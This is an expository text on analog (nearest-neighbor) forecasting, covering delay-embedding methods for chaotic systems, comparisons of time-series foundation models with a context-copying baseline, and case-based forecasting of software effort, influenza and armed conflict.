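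When forecasts are tested on later data, correlation can mislead because it is unaffected by a constant error. Forecasts that are always 10 too low can still score 1. The root-mean-square error includes constant errors, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the series gives a score of 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for always predicting the average. If the forecaster has used the test period to choose m or k, the best score will be somewhat too good, and a fair score requires further data that has not been used.

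### When the level has shifted

Suppose the two latest values are 10 higher, at (14, 16). They still rise by 2, but no pair in the library is close to them. The nearest is (6, 9), at a distance of 10.6, and copying the value that followed it gives a forecast of 5.

The forecaster can avoid this by subtracting each pair's mean before matching. The target and (3, 5) then both become (−1, +1), so they match exactly. The value after (3, 5) was 8, which is 4 above that pair's mean. Adding 4 to the target's mean of 15 gives a forecast of 19.

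This adjustment assumes that the level has no effect on what happens next, but there is some reason to doubt that in the library. Subtracting the mean turns both (3, 6) and (6, 9) into (−1.5, +1.5), but the series rose to 9 after the first and fell to 5 after the second. An animal population that runs short of food when it is large would behave like this. The adjustment would then remove the most useful information for the forecast, which is the population's level.

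A forecaster who thinks the series has grown by a factor, not by a fixed amount, would divide by the mean instead. For (14, 16), this produces a tie between (2, 3) and (6, 9), which give forecasts of 36 and 10. The library has no value above 9, so it cannot show whether 10, 19 or 36 is the most plausible. Testing the adjustments on later parts of the library would show which one works for levels between 2 and 9, but applying the result at 15 requires some other reason to think the system works the same way there.

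### Weighted averages and local lines

George Sugihara and Robert May introduced a widely used weighted average, simplex projection, in 1990. It uses m + 1 neighbors, the smallest number that can surround a point in m dimensions, such as the three corners of a triangle in a plane. The original version looked for neighbors that surround the target, while current software simply takes the nearest m + 1 by default. A common choice of weight for a neighbor at distance d_i is

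w_i = e^(−d_i/d_1),

where d_1 is the distance to the nearest neighbor. In the worked example, the three nearest pairs get 51, 34 and 15 percent of the total weight, and the forecast is 7.9.

Averaging the neighbors' successors gives a biased forecast if the neighbors lie mostly on one side of the target. Suppose the state is a single number that doubles at each step, and the target is 10. If the nearest states in the library are 7, 8 and 9, their successors are 14, 16 and 18, which average 16. Adding the average change of 8 to the target gives 18. A straight line fitted through the three cases gives the correct answer, 20.

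Platzer and colleagues showed that all three methods are versions of one formula:

forecast = s̄ + S(x − ā).

Here x is the target state, ā is the average of its neighbors and s̄ is the average of their successors. S is a slope, or a matrix of slopes if the state has several components. Averaging sets S to 0, and copying the change sets it to 1 (or the identity matrix). Local linear forecasting estimates S by regressing the successors on the neighbors, which gives S = 2 in the example.

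If the rule that takes each state to its successor is smooth, it is approximately linear over a small enough region. Near the target, a state's successor is therefore approximately a constant plus J times the state's displacement from the target. J is the Jacobian matrix, which contains the rate at which each component of the successor changes with each component of the present state. Each neighbor and its successor give one observation of this relationship, so with enough neighbors a forecaster can estimate J by regression, and so approximate the system's local behavior without knowing its equations.

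Error due to changed rules affects all three methods equally, but their other errors differ. Averaging leaves an error of about J(ā − x), and copying the change leaves (J − I)(ā − x), where I is the identity matrix. A good linear fit removes these errors, which are proportional to distance, and leaves only those that grow with the square of the distance. Halving the distance to every neighbor would halve the error of an off-center average and reduce that of the linear fit by three-quarters.

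Estimating the slopes takes more neighbors than averaging does. With m components, a linear fit has m slopes and a constant, so it needs at least m + 1 neighbors. With only that many, it reproduces every random error in them exactly. In the worked example, a plane through the three nearest cases gives a forecast of 5.5, although the two best matches led to 9 and 8. The constructed analog from those three pairs gives the same forecast, with weights of −0.5 on the best match and 1 and 0.5 on the other two.

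Platzer and colleagues tested an eight-variable version of Lorenz's 1996 model with nine analogs, the minimum for ordinary regression on eight variables. In one example, the slopes estimated by ordinary regression had a root-mean-square error of 2.66. Describing the analogs by their leading patterns reduced this to 0.19. The error fell to 0.095 when they forecast each variable from only its own value and those of the two variables on either side. That method relied on knowing that the model's equations link each variable only to nearby ones.

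Using more neighbors does not always make it possible to estimate the missing slopes. The attractor of Lorenz's 1963 model is nearly flat over small regions, so the neighbors vary in two directions and contain little information about the third. This makes the full equations hard to recover but affects forecasts less. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* points out that a forecaster needs only the part of the rule that applies on the attractor.

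Sugihara's S-map, from 1994, fits a line to the whole library instead of a fixed number of neighbors. Each case gets a weight of

w_i = e^(−θ d_i/d̄),

where d̄ is the average distance from the target. With θ = 0, every case counts equally and the method fits one line for all targets. As θ rises, nearby cases count for more, and the line can have a different slope in each part of the attractor. Park and colleagues tried this on tent-map data with added noise. The correlation was 0.71 when θ was almost 0, reached at least 0.75 at moderate values and fell to 0.68 at θ = 9, where too few cases had any real influence on the line.

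### How many neighbors?

In the worked example, the plain average is 9 with one neighbor, 8.5 with two, 7 with three and 4.9 with all eight. The average of all eight is the climatology forecast.

Increasing the number of neighbors, k, reduces the forecast's random error (its variance) but increases the systematic error from poorer matches (its bias). A small k suits a long, accurate record, because there is little noise to average out, while a large k suits a noisy record or a high effective dimension.

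Forecasters usually choose k, the number of neighbors, by testing a range of values. For local linear fits, the best k also helps show whether the system is linear. If a linear rule with random disturbances produced the series, a single linear fit to all the data forecasts best, because it uses the most cases. If a fit to a small neighborhood forecasts better, the rule is probably nonlinear. Ellner and colleagues report that Martin Casdagli applied this test to measles in New York City and found that nonlinear models had errors 25 percent smaller than the linear one.

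Lillekjendlie and colleagues compared the best local linear model with a single global linear model on a range of systems. The global model tended to be more accurate for very noisy or high-dimensional systems, and the local models for the rest. *Locally linear prediction*, a guide to forecasting software from the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems, recommends local linear models when the data follow a smooth rule to within about 5 percent.

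### The convection experiment of 1987

Farmer and Sidorowich (1987) combined delay embedding with local fitting in *Predicting chaotic time series*, a short paper that started much of this research. They tested the combination on the Mackey–Glass equation and on two laboratory flows: convection in a fluid heated from below and the flow of a fluid between rotating cylinders.

In the convection test described by Lillekjendlie and colleagues, the fluid was a mixture of two kinds of helium, and its attractor had a dimension of about 3.1. Farmer and Sidorowich fitted local linear models to delay vectors of 4, 6 and 15 values and compared them with a single global linear model that used 15. They forecast further ahead by repeating short steps. The local models were clearly more accurate, even with four values. Takens' theorem would have required seven values for this attractor, but the later result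 on prediction requires only four. Fitting curved surfaces to the neighbors brought no significant improvement.

Copying the single nearest neighbor did much worse than fitting local lines in a comparison that Lillekjendlie and colleagues compiled from several studies of the Mackey–Glass equation. Most of the methods used 500 training cases and delay vectors of four values. In forecasts 84 time units ahead, local lines were about as accurate as the neural networks of the time, while copying was one of only two methods that did badly. The data contained no noise, so copying's simplicity did nothing to offset the errors from imperfect matches.

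### Can a loss of skill reveal chaos?

In 1990, Sugihara and May used forecasts to test whether irregular data come from chaos or from noise. If random measurement errors blur a regular cycle, a forecast ten steps ahead should be about as good as one a single step ahead. In a chaotic system, small mismatches grow, so skill should fall as the lead time increases. In the tent-map test by Park and colleagues, the correlation fell from 0.96 one step ahead to 0.68 at three steps, 0.23 at five and close to zero from the seventh step onward.

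Sugihara and May then examined measles in New York City, using 432 monthly counts from 1928 to 1963, before vaccination changed the disease's behavior. They took the month-to-month changes, used the first half as the library and forecast the second half. Forecast skill declined with lead time for measles and for marine plankton, but stayed roughly constant for chickenpox. They concluded that measles and plankton were chaotic, and that chickenpox followed a yearly cycle with added noise.

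The test can separate chaos from measurement error, but other kinds of noise also make forecast skill decline. Ellner and colleagues give the examples of unusual weather and teachers' strikes, which alter how a disease spreads and not just how it is measured. They concluded that the decline generally cannot distinguish chaos from such shocks. For example, a series in which each value is 0.8 times the last plus a random shock is linear and not chaotic, yet the best possible forecast's correlation with the actual value falls from 0.80 at one step ahead to 0.33 at five and 0.11 at ten.

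Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, proposed telling the two apart by how forecast error grows with lead time. In a chaotic system, the error at first grows exponentially, while in the random sequences they studied it grows as a power of lead time. The test requires an accurate record, because the exponential phase ends once errors become large.

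Ellner and colleagues reanalyzed the epidemic data by using eight statistics to compare each series with artificial linear series that had the same overall pattern of correlations. Of 12 measles series, 10 differed significantly from the linear ones on at least one statistic, compared with 3 of 10 series for other diseases. With eight independent tests at the 5 percent level, about a third of purely linear series would show such a difference by chance, so only the measles result is convincing. It is evidence that the dynamics are nonlinear, but not that they are chaotic. Ellner and colleagues also estimated how fast small differences grow and found that the epidemics were stable, though often close to the boundary with chaos.

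Later models of how measles spreads have partly restored the claim that epidemics in American cities were chaotic. *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, published in 2016, describes simulations that began with slightly different numbers of infected and susceptible people. These small differences led to very different patterns of epidemics in US cities but not in British ones. Long-range forecasts were therefore feasible for Britain but not for the United States, where nobody could measure the starting numbers precisely enough.

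## Do neural forecasting models do more than copy the nearest past pattern?

A nearest-neighbor forecast uses only the record of the system being forecast, while a time-series foundation model also draws on data from other systems. Developers train this kind of neural network once, on a large collection of series such as electricity use, road traffic and sales, and then apply it to new series without retraining. The user supplies a stretch of recent values, called the context, and the network predicts the next values. The network may have learned general rules about how systems change, or it may just search the context for a stretch like the latest one and copy what came next, which would make it a compute-heavy form of analog forecasting.

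Zhang and Gilpin noticed that Chronos, a foundation model from Amazon, often forecast chaotic series by repeating part of the context. They called this context parroting, wrote a short program that does only this, and compared it with Chronos and five other models.

### The copying program

The program works as follows:

1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Find the earlier stretch of D values closest to them, leaving out the most recent stretches.
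3. Copy everything that followed that stretch, up to the end of the context.
4. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied piece.

This is a nearest-neighbor forecast in a delay embedding. Unlike simplex projection, it uses a single neighbor, and it searches only once, however long the forecast is. A long forecast therefore repeats itself exactly, which a chaotic system never does.

Zhang and Gilpin tested it on 135 chaotic systems with three to six variables, taken from published models in fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. They simulated each system at 30 values per Lyapunov time and picked 20 random starting points. In the main comparison, each method received 512 values, about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next 300 values of each variable separately. Five of the models (Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE and Moirai) have 11 million to 500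 million parameters and were trained on general collections of time series. The sixth, DynaMix, is a much smaller network trained on chaotic systems.

The main error measure was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

sMAPE = (200/T) Σ_t |x_t − x̂_t| / (|x_t| + |x̂_t|),

where x_t is the true value, x̂_t is the forecast and T is the number of values. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible score is 200. Nobody can forecast the exact values of a chaotic system far ahead, so Zhang and Gilpin also measured how closely the forecast states matched the system's attractor. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number for how much two distributions differ.

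Copying beat all six models on both measures. It also used about a millionth of the computation Chronos needed. The table gives results from a version of the test with noise added to the series. The forecast range is the time until the error passes a fixed threshold. The series have a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would give a squared error of about 1.

| Method | Forecast range in Lyapunov times, 0.1% noise | Forecast range in Lyapunov times, 10% noise | Squared error at one Lyapunov time, 0.1% noise |
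|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.17 | 1.04 | 0.183 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.268 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.394 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.315 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.473 |

Chronos is the model best known for copying past patterns, but it did better than copying when the context was short. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it can also continue a local trend, which helps when the context is too short to contain a good match.

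The comparison also included four systems with more dimensions. Copying had the smallest average error on heart recordings and on measurements from 28 connected electronic circuits, and it tied with Moirai on simulated oscillators. Moirai and Time-MoE were slightly more accurate than copying on simulated turbulence, and they also beat it on the heart recordings when measured by squared error.

### How a network could learn to match

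Chronos is built like a language model. It sorts each value into one of a fixed set of bins and treats the bins as tokens, the units into which a language model divides text. Language models have attention heads, which transfer information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some, called induction heads, complete repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head predicts B.

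*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, explains how an induction head copies from earlier text in a small network. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the next token should be C. An earlier head has added some information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C contains a trace of B. At the second B, the induction head finds the position with that trace and copies C from it. When researchers disabled such heads, the network became worse at using its context. The heads appear abruptly during training, just as the network's ability to learn from context improves sharply.

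An induction head is therefore a nearest-neighbor search that matches a single token. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several heads together could match a longer stretch, as their program does. Such matching may explain why language models trained only on text can forecast numerical series.

Attention also resembles the weighted averages used in nearest-neighbor forecasting. In a simplified form, its forecast is

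ŷ = Σ_j w_j y_j, with w_j = e^(q·x_j/τ) / Σ_i e^(q·x_i/τ).

Here q is the latest stretch, x_j is an earlier one, y_j is what followed it, and q·x_j measures how similar the two stretches are. If τ is very small, nearly all the weight goes to the most similar stretch, and the network copies what followed it. If τ is very large, every stretch counts equally, and the forecast is the average of all the y_j in the context.

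This shows that a network of this type could copy, but nobody has traced the mechanism through a large forecasting model. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) write in *Test-Time Forecasting* that researchers understand little about how learning from context arises in models that forecast continuous values.

### Why some forecasts go flat

TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt failed differently. Their forecasts of chaotic series often stopped oscillating and settled near the average. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) trace this to the error measure each model was trained to minimize.

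Suppose the next value will be 0 or 1 with equal probability. A forecast of c has an expected squared error of

½c² + ½(1 − c)²,

which is smallest at c = ½, a value that never occurs. Training on squared error therefore favors the mean of the possible outcomes, and training on absolute error favors the median. Chronos instead learned to assign a probability to each bin, so it can settle on one of the likely outcomes. When Yu and colleagues gave the models a random series of zeros and ones, TimesFM moved toward ½ while Chronos chose 0 or 1.

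In a chaotic system, the possible futures eventually spread over the whole attractor, and their mean is the climatology forecast. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error therefore goes flat at long range. By then, a stretch copied from the past is unrelated to what actually happens, and its expected squared error is twice that of climatology because both the copy and the truth vary around that mean.

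The ranking is reversed on sMAPE. Zhang and Gilpin shifted each series to an average of zero, and a forecast of exactly zero always scores 200 unless the true value is also zero. Copying an unrelated stretch of the series would score about 144 if the values followed a bell-shaped distribution. Part of copying's advantage at long range therefore comes from the measure. Copying also had the lowest squared error at one Lyapunov time, so its short-range advantage isn't a result of using sMAPE.

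Comparing Chronos with Chronos-Bolt shows how much the training objective and the representation of input values matter. The two models have similar designs, sizes and training data, but Chronos-Bolt's developers replaced the rounding of input values with a continuous representation and trained the model on a form of absolute error. They validated these changes on standard benchmarks of ordinary series, where the original Chronos is often not among the best models. On chaotic series, Chronos-Bolt is much worse than Chronos. Yu and colleagues found that Chronos concentrates its attention on the most relevant part of the context, which makes it good at copying, while Chronos-Bolt spreads its attention more widely.

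### Longer contexts and the attractor's dimension

The distance to the nearest analog shrinks as M^(−1/D) in a library of M independent states with effective dimension D. Zhang and Gilpin applied the same reasoning to a context of L values. The error one step ahead is on average proportional to the distance to the best match, so it should fall as

error ∝ L^(−1/d),

where d is the dimension of the attractor.

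They then measured how quickly the error from copying fell as the context grew in each chaotic system. The rank correlation between the measured exponents and 1/d was about 0.85, so systems with fewer dimensions tended to gain more from a longer context, as the theory predicts. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the systems, so it would be just as high if every measured exponent were half the predicted one.

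Earlier researchers had found that when language models forecast numerical series, their error also falls as a power of the context length. Copying would explain this, but so would other methods. For example, local linear fits leave an error proportional to the square of the distance to the neighboring points, so their error should fall as L^(−2/d), where L is the context length and d is the system's dimension. Measuring a network's exponent on systems of known dimension could help show which method the network resembles.

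Both the formula and the copying program assume that the system's rules stay the same. The program cannot follow even a gradual rise in the level of a series, but newer foundation models do so easily. Most of the evidence for the program comes from simulated systems with few dimensions, where a few hundred values are likely to include a close match.

### Networks that beat copying

Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a network, *Panda*, entirely on chaotic systems. They started with 129 known systems, randomly changed their constants and joined them in pairs so that one drove the other. They kept the combinations that were chaotic, about 20,000 new systems. Panda forecasts all of a system's variables together, while most foundation models treat each one separately, and this matters when the variables affect one another. In recordings from connected electronic circuits, Panda's advantage over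 a version of Chronos trained on the same systems grew as the connections became stronger.

Another experiment with Panda kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the number of systems it came from. Panda's error on unfamiliar systems fell steadily as the number of training systems rose from about 156 to 20,000. The network evidently learned something from the more varied data that it could use on new systems.

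*ChaosNexus* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced another network trained on these systems and compared it directly with copying. The test used about 9,300 systems made in the same way. The Panda team had kept 20 of the 129 original systems, and all systems derived from them, out of the training data. Every method received 512 values. Lower numbers are better in all columns.

| Method | sMAPE over 128 steps | sMAPE over 512 steps | Difference from true attractor | Error in attractor dimension |
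|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNexus | 68.9 | 100.3 | 1.2 | 0.203 |
| Panda | 69.6 | 102.3 | 2.4 | 0.227 |
| Chronos, further trained on chaotic systems | 69.8 | 100.8 | 2.7 | 0.210 |
| DynaMix | 70.4 | 103.0 | 6.9 | 0.145 |
| Chronos | 82.7 | 103.0 | 11.7 | 0.219 |
| Copying | 92.1 | 114.4 | 6.1 | 0.106 |

Copying was clearly less accurate than the networks trained on chaotic systems. Most of the difference came from the training data, since further training brought Chronos almost level with ChaosNexus over 128 steps. Copying still reproduced the attractor's dimension best, probably because a copied stretch is a piece of the real attractor. But that piece covers only part of the attractor, which may be why copying did worse on the measure in the column before dimension.

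Even ordinary Chronos beat copying in this test, whereas Zhang and Gilpin found the opposite. This may be because the paired systems have more dimensions than the original ones, so 512 values contain fewer close matches. The test also favors ChaosNexus and Panda, because their training systems were generated by the same procedure as the test systems.

### A better nearest-neighbor rule

A forecaster can also beat copying without a large network. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, removed parts of DynaMix one after another while checking that it still worked. What remained was essentially this rule:

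next state = s(a) + α(x − a).

Here x is the forecast's current state, a is the nearest state in the context and s(a) is the successor of a. This is the general nearest-neighbor formula with one neighbor and a single number α as the slope. With α = 0 the rule copies the successor, and with α = 1 it copies the change from a to s(a). It searches for a new neighbor after every step.

Hemmer and colleagues proved that copying cannot produce chaos. With α = 0, every forecast state is one of the finitely many states in the context, so one eventually recurs and the forecast cycles from then on. If α is slightly above 1, the gap between the forecast and its neighbor grows until a different state becomes the nearest. The forecast can then move over the attractor without repeating.

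They fitted α on 54 chaotic systems in two ways. Minimizing the error one step ahead mostly gave values below 1, which make the forecast stay close to the context. Matching the shape of the attractor over a long forecast gave a typical value of 1.01. The rule's Lyapunov exponents had a correlation of about 0.90 with the true ones under the second method, compared with 0.18 under the first. Training on short-range accuracy can therefore make a model more likely to copy, even when the system is chaotic.

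The rule matched or outperformed much larger models, including foundation models, on several measures. With α fixed at 1.006, a value estimated from other systems, it needed no fitting and was still comparable to networks trained separately on each system. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) similarly reports that a model with no training outperformed fully trained ones on average across the 135 chaotic systems. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a system's rules.

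The models in *Test-Time Forecasting* come closer to learning rules. For each new context, they repeatedly adjust a small set of numbers until a rule of motion fits the observed steps, then use that rule to forecast. A version with only 17 parameters was tested on a substance that drifts with a current and spreads out. It recovered the relative strength of the two processes, even for values outside its training range, which a program that copies a past stretch cannot do.

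### Searching a library before forecasting

A foundation model can also use more past cases than fit in its context. A retrieval-augmented forecaster searches a separate library for similar stretches of data and gives the network both the matches and what followed them.

*Decouple to Reuse* (2026) describes one such system, RAFT. It measures similarity at several time resolutions by correlation, which ignores a series' level and scale. It then averages what followed the matches, giving closer matches more weight, and a small network combines this average with the current values. *TS-RAG* (2025) compares a foundation model's internal representations of stretches of a series instead of their raw values. A trained component then sets the weight of each retrieved case.

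*ECHO* (2026) corrects a foundation model's forecasts using similar past cases and the errors the model made in them. It does not change the model or need access to its internals. The analog ensemble corrects weather models in a similar way. A simpler method adds the retrieved cases to the model's context, but this helps only if the model can use them.

Ordinary time series offer more good matches than chaotic ones. Liu and colleagues found that electricity use, transformer temperatures and exchange rates vary mostly at a few frequencies, while chaotic systems vary at many. Electricity use on a Monday morning, for example, closely matches use on earlier Mondays. But people's habits and the number of customers change, so similar patterns may still be followed by different outcomes. To account for this, SARAF, another system that *Decouple to Reuse* describes, estimates how stationary a dataset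 is and adjusts the variety of the cases it retrieves.

### When learning adds something

Learned dynamics are most useful when the context contains no close match but the network has learned from many related systems. This most likely explains why Panda and ChaosNexus succeed on paired systems, and possibly why Chronos succeeds on short contexts. Learned dynamics can also help when the level of a series drifts. Copying is much harder to outperform when the context is long and comes from a low-dimensional stationary system.

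*Noise Titration* (2026) found a similar divide. On chaotic systems, a trained model called FERN had squared errors 10 to 100 times smaller than those of foundation models, but its advantage was much smaller on series without chaos, where the recent past is a good guide to the near future and copying works well.

Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing models on tasks that copying cannot solve, such as estimating an unmeasured quantity or forecasting a system after a change in conditions has produced behavior absent from the context.

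## How well do similar cases forecast human affairs?

Forecasters can compare delay vectors directly because each contains values of the same quantity. Software projects differ in budget, team, programming language and client, and it is unclear how many extra programmers matter as much as a change of client. People who forecast from past cases usually settle such questions by judgment. Some researchers instead calculate similarity from recorded features, so they can apply the same rule to hundreds of past cases and measure its errors.

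### The case-based reasoning cycle

Researchers in artificial intelligence call the general procedure case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided it into four steps:

1. Retrieve the past case or cases most similar to the new one.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal after testing it.
4. Retain the new case for future use.

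One example is a drilling engineer who has lived through two blowouts and recognizes the same combination of readings at a new well. Another is a financial consultant who advises against a loan because an earlier borrower was in similar trouble. The first two steps amount to an analog forecast, although the reuse step may also adjust the old solution to fit the new case. The last two steps let the forecaster learn, because each outcome shows whether the match was good and adds a case to the library. Both benefits depend on outcomes arriving soon enough to use.

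A physician who is reminded of an earlier patient should compare the two by symptoms rather than hair color. Some programs use general knowledge to identify which features matter. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored a causal explanation with each patient's case and searched for similar cases mainly by the inferred condition of the heart. Programs without such knowledge compare the recorded features directly, and Aamodt and Plaza noted that these programs need a relatively large number of cases to compensate. Most of the forecasting methods below are of this simpler kind.

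### The similarity-weighted average

Let x be the features of the new case, x_i those of a past case and y_i its outcome. The function s(x_i, x) gives the similarity between the two cases as a number that is never negative. The forecast is

forecast = Σ s(x_i, x) y_i / Σ s(x_i, x).

If three past projects took 10, 16 and 30 months, and their similarities to a new project are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the forecast is the average weighted by similarity, which is 20.4/1.4, or about 14.6 months.

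Statisticians call this method kernel regression. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (2019) describes a version in which similarity is e^(−λg), where g is the distance between two cases. Raising λ moves the forecast from the plain average toward the outcome of the nearest case. A single number also controls this in the simplified attention formula for neural networks. In the example, the forecast is 18.7 months with λ = 0, 12.1 months with λ doubled from its original value, and close to 10 months with a very large λ.

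The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler asked what assumptions would make this kind of reasoning the only consistent one. Their 1995 theory concerned decisions. As *A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT* (2021) restates it, a case consists of a problem, the action taken and the result, and a person's memory is a set of such cases. The person rates each action by adding up the values of its past results, each weighted by how similar the old problem is to the new one. An untried action gets a rating of zero.

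Gilboa, Schmeidler and their coauthors later extended the theory to prediction, in work that *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) treats as the foundation of the field. Their main assumption, the combination axiom, is that if two separate sets of cases each make rain more plausible than sunshine, the two sets together must do so too. A related assumption for probabilities is that the forecast from the combined sets must lie between the forecasts from each. If the order of the cases also doesn't matter, and the cases are varied enough, the forecast must be a similarity-weighted average.

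Sensible forecasters often violate these harmless-sounding assumptions. Suppose a shop with 10 employees sells $1 million of goods, one with 20 sells $2 million, and we want to forecast sales for one with 30. Someone who knew only the first shop might say $1 million, and someone who knew only the second might say $2 million. A person who knew both could see a trend and say $3 million, which is outside the range the axiom allows. The axioms also don't specify the function s. They show that a forecaster who reasons this way is consistent, but not that the forecasts will be accurate.

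### Estimating similarity from outcomes

In 2006 Gilboa, Schmeidler and Offer Lieberman proposed estimating s from the data, an approach called empirical similarity. *Empirical Similarity for Absent Data Generation in Imbalanced Classification* (2015) applies the idea to sorting cases into categories. A common choice of function is

s(x_i, x) = exp(−Σ_j w_j (x_ij − x_j)²),

where w_j is the weight of feature j. A large weight means that even a small difference in that feature makes two cases dissimilar, and a weight of zero removes the feature.

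To find the weights, the researcher puts the cases in time order and forecasts each outcome from the earlier ones. The best weights are those that minimize the sum of squared errors,

Σ_t (y_t − ŷ_t)²,

where ŷ_t is the forecast for case t. If the errors follow a bell curve with a constant spread, these are also the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The learned masks in climate forecasting serve the same purpose, with a place on the map as the feature.

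The original axioms assume a fixed s, so they no longer apply when the weights are estimated. Two sets of cases may each be too small to show that a feature matters, but large enough when combined. The combined forecast can then differ from both separate forecasts.

### Software projects

Managers have to estimate the cost of a software project before anyone has written the program. In the 1980s the standard formulas required the number of lines of code, which was seldom known until near the end of the project. They also did badly outside the companies for which they were developed. *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (Shepperd and Schofield, 1997) proposed searching for similar completed projects instead.

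To estimate a project's effort, Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield scaled each feature by its range and combined the effort required by the nearest projects, usually two to five. They tested this on nine datasets with 275 projects in total, using each project in turn as the target and the others as the library, and excluded anything a manager could not have known at the start. They compared the method with stepwise regression, which fits a linear formula and adds or drops features according to how much they help. Analogy was as good as regression or better on all nine datasets.

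Later comparisons were less uniform. Shepperd (2025), in a retrospective with the same title, summarized two reviews.

| Review | Analogy better | Regression better | No clear difference | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mair and Shepperd | 9 | 7 | 4 | Papers |
| Idri and colleagues | 36 | 4 | 0 | Pairs of study and dataset |

The two reviews' results may differ partly because a paper that tests analogy on six datasets counts once in the first review and up to six times in the second. Shepperd concluded that analogy is competitive with regression but that the evidence is inconsistent, partly because results vary with the dataset and how researchers configure the method.

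He also acknowledged weaknesses in the original study. He and Schofield had hoped that analogy would win, and he thought this might have unconsciously influenced their choices. They reported the best result for each dataset but not how much results varied. One of their measures, the average error as a percentage of the true effort, favors methods that guess low, because an underestimate can be wrong by at most 100 percent while an overestimate can be wrong by any amount. Nobody can now rerun the study exactly, because some of the data have disappeared and the program no longer runs.

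The distance formula was also sensitive to outliers. If teams range from 2 to 10 people, the largest and smallest are a full unit apart. Adding one project with a team of 200 shrinks that gap to 0.04, so team size hardly affects which of the ordinary projects are nearest. Later researchers found that weighting every feature equally was usually a poor choice, and that selecting features was important but often took a lot of computing. They also tried adjusting the old project's effort to suit the new one, and simple linear adjustments tended to beat sophisticated ones.

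Even a perfect match on every feature leaves room for luck. A project may have finished early because nobody fell ill, and the next one cannot count on that. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of matched cases and σ² the variance of outcomes. Always forecasting the average gives an expected squared error of σ². Copying the outcome of one match gives 2(1 − r)σ², which is smaller only if r is above 0.5. The remedy is to move from the average only part of the way toward the match:

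forecast = average + r × (outcome of match − average).

The error is then (1 − r²)σ². With r = 0.4, copying the matched outcome gives 20 percent more error than predicting the average, while the partial adjustment gives 16 percent less. A weak similarity can therefore be useful if the forecaster moves only part of the way from the average toward the matched outcome.

### Influenza

In 2003 Cécile Viboud and colleagues used analogs to forecast influenza in France. They had 938 consecutive weeks of surveillance data from 1984 to 2002, for the whole country and its 21 regions, according to *Learning from the past*. *Predicting influenza with dynamical methods* explains that the method assumes that epidemics, like weather, are deterministic and continuous.

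Viboud and colleagues compared the analogs with autoregressive models, which forecast a fixed weighted sum of recent values. For regional forecasts, the correlation between the analog forecasts and observed cases fell from 0.81 one week ahead to 0.66 ten weeks ahead, while the correlation for the autoregressive models fell from 0.73 to −0.09. The large gap at ten weeks calls for some caution because influenza is seasonal and past stretches contain information about the season. The average for each week of the year would be a harder baseline to beat at that range.

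*Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong* used past epidemics in a cruder way. Whenever influenza rose above its usual level, the study drew a past epidemic at random and assumed that the new one would take just as long to peak. A forecast counted as correct if the peak came within a week of the predicted date. This was a baseline for the study's more elaborate methods, which combine a transmission model with incoming data. It would also be a good baseline for analog methods, since any gain over a random draw must come from choosing the right cases.

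The Hong Kong record for all strains combined contained only 19 epidemics in 15 years. The French record is similar, since its 938 weeks cover about 18 winters. It contains hundreds of examples of how influenza changes from one week to the next, but fewer than 20 of how severe a whole winter is.

COVID-19 had no earlier epidemics to search, so *Learning from the past* extends the method by matching a country's recent infection curve with earlier parts of the curves from many other countries. A new disease can provide usable past cases to match against if it reaches different places at different times.

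### Armed conflict

The most detailed recent tests concern deaths in war. In *A shape-based approach to conflict forecasting* (2022), Chadefaux matched a country's recent sequence of monthly deaths with past sequences from any country. The forecast was an average over the entire record, weighted by similarity. It had a lower squared error than the benchmark in a forecasting competition, but the forecasts were mostly flat because thousands of dissimilar sequences, each with a little weight, together outweighed the similar ones.

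Thomas Chadefaux, Thomas Schincariol and Hannah Frank corrected this in 2025 with a program called Shape finder. Schincariol (2026) includes the study in the thesis *The Geometry of Instability*. The program works as follows:

1. Take the last ten months of deaths in a country and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compare them with every stretch of 8 to 12 months in any country since 1989.
3. Keep the closest matches, and at least five of them.
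4. Sort what happened in the 12 months after each match into groups of similar histories.
5. Forecast the average of the largest group.

The distance measure, dynamic time warping, can stretch or compress time. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2, 3, 2, 0.5, 1 both rise and then fall, but the second peaks one step earlier. Their ordinary distance is 2.29, and warping reduces it to 1.12. The program can therefore match a war that escalated in three months with one that took four.

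The three researchers tested Shape finder on 2022 and 2023 against ViEWS, a leading system that combines many models and uses up to hundreds of variables, and against two simple baselines. One baseline always predicted zero deaths, and the other repeated the recent past. Most countries have no deaths in most months, so predicting zero is hard to beat, and ViEWS did not have a significantly lower squared error. Shape finder had a larger error than ViEWS but was better at predicting rises and falls. A combination of the two did best on both measures. It mostly used Shape finder when the pattern had occurred more than three times before and at least half of the matched histories fell into the largest group. About two-thirds of its forecasts met these conditions.

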